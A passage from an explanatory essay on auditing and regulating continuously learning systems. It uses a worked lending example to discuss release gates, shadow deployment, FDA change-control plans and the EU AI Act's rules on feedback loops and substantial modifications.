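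For a small system, the update rule could be restricted to a set of acceptable models. With evenly spread incomes, the example lender's gap is at most 5 points whenever w1 is positive and the size of w2 is no more than 0.05 × w1. The lender could keep w1 above a small minimum and cut w2 back to that range after each update, which takes a single multiplication. The limit has to stay fixed, because if each version's gap only had to be within 0.1 points of the previous one's, 350 updates in a day could move the gap by 35 points.

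### Testing each version before release

Many properties have no simple formula that an update rule could enforce. An operator can still use a release gate, which keeps an updated version away from real decisions until it has passed a set of tests:

1. The live system makes decisions with fixed weights.
2. A copy learns from the outcomes.
3. At set times, the operator freezes the copy and tests it.
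4. If the copy passes, it replaces the live version. If it fails, the live version stays in use.

Cursor tests each candidate version of its Composer model in much the same way before release. For the example lender, the tests could cover all 202 possible applicants. In the earlier case, where one default made the lender refuse everyone in the marked postcodes, such tests would have caught the new weights before the lender used them on applicants.

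A gate also makes an ordinary audit useful again, because one tested version now makes many decisions, but the live system learns more slowly. The table shows this for a lender with 1,000 applicants and 350 loans a day.

| New version | Applicants per tested version | Updates held back before a release |
|---|---|---|
| After every loan | Fewer than 3 | None |
| Every hour | About 42 | About 15 |
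| Every day | 1,000 | 350 |
| Every week | 7,000 | 2,450 |

Suppose fraudsters find a new way to get loans and soon account for one loan in ten. Even if the copy learns to refuse them almost at once, the live lender will make up to 35 fraudulent loans before a daily release and up to 245 before a weekly one. Slow testing adds to the delay. An operator could allow emergency releases, but these would need either a shorter set of tests or a return to an older version that had already passed.

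If the copy continues learning from the rejected weights, it may keep failing while the live version becomes more and more out of date. The operator can return the copy to the last approved weights, but then has to decide which of the new data to reuse.

Tests based on samples also produce errors, and repeated attempts make an error more likely. If an unfair version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, an operator who submits 14 such versions has about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The lender avoids this problem by checking every possible applicant, but an operator of a large model cannot check every possible input.

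Developers can test an update on real cases before release without affecting anyone. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives the same inputs as the live one, but nobody acts on its outputs. This gives a lender incomplete evidence, because it can't learn whether applicants approved only by the new version would have repaid.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a legal procedure that resembles a release gate. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission to sell a medical device, and a significant change may require a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on requesting advance permission to change devices that use AI. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the agency has authorised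 a manufacturer's plan for changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA regulated loans, the example lender's plan might allow new weights every night within stated limits, describe the tests on the 202 possible applicants, and explain what could go wrong.

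The plan moves part of the review from each new version to the procedure that produces it, as an audit of the update rule does. It works best for a system with separate, tested releases. A device that changed after every patient would need either a validation method fast enough to run between patients or a proof that no update could break the limits.

The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices based on generative AI, which can change in more ways. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model, the prompts, the safeguards and the user interface. Many manufacturers build on another company's model, so they may not control all of these changes. The agency's discussion paper includes shadow deployment as one possible source of evidence that a device works in clinical conditions.

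National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper recognises that continuous adjustment is possible after deployment, and that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA published the paper in August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The paper creates no procedure for such devices yet, because it is neither guidance nor draft guidance.

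### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

The example lender is in such a loop once it refuses every flagged applicant. A limit on w2 makes this less likely but does not prevent it, because falls in w0 and w1 can also push every flagged applicant below 0.5. Approving a few refused applicants at random would break the loop but cause some extra defaults.

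Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Without this exception, a lender might have to decide after every loan whether its system needed a new assessment.

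How well the exception fits such a lender depends on what counts as determining a change in advance. The lender cannot list its future weights, because they depend on who repays, but it can state its update rule, the limits on each weight and the resulting limits on its scores. The Act also requires a description of the technical measures that keep the system compliant, and a proved invariant would be a strong example. It is harder to predetermine the performance of a large model that learns continuously, because nobody can derive its future error rates from its update rule. Its provider would have a better case if each version had to meet fixed minimum results before release.

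Neither provision will bind a credit-scoring lender until the postponed high-risk duties take effect in December 2027. Courts and regulators have therefore had little opportunity to decide how precise a predetermined change must be.

### Systems already in use

These methods all require someone to plan for auditing. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that operators have no excuse for not doing so, because no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build each system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose, so an auditor can examine the builders' goals, assumptions and evidence even when the mechanism is hard to follow. When outsiders cannot understand a system, he attributes this to the choices of those who control it.

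Kroll supports this with examples from engineering. Aircraft are very complex, but their designers start from invariants, such as that a pilot's control always moves the matching part of the plane. They then choose a design that guarantees this, for example by adding a second motor in case the first fails. He also considers it malpractice not to make results reproducible when they should be, since engineers can make even systems that use randomness repeat their results.

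The example lender fits his argument well. Its designer could limit the postcode weight with one extra instruction, and storing a year of weights takes only a few megabytes, so an operator who did neither could hardly blame the technology.

The argument is a weaker guide to what an auditor can find out. If a lender never recorded its past weights, blaming the lender does not recover them, and the woman it refused last year still cannot learn why. An operator can also decide that a system is good enough without understanding it. In Kroll's example, an advertising company keeps its system because it makes money, though it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. The profit is not evidence that the system treats people fairly.

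Kroll accepts part of this objection. He writes that not all systems are easy to analyse and that they "must be designed to support analysis". A year earlier, Kroll and colleagues had written that the tools available during design are far more powerful than those added to a finished system. But they also described the decision to use a system that nobody can interpret as a design choice. On that view, the operator of a large model is responsible for choosing it, even if nobody could now make it fully understandable.

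Operators can still add some protection to a system that is already running. They can start a log, put a release gate in front of new versions, or stop the updates until they have done both. The example lender could also introduce the limit on w2, but the proof would not apply until the lender raised its original postcode weight from −0.05, which is outside the permitted range, to −0.02. If its other starting weights stayed the same, this would lower the income that a flagged applicant needs from 0.70 to 0.64. The lender would then have to decide what to do about the flagged applicants with incomes between those figures whom it had already refused.
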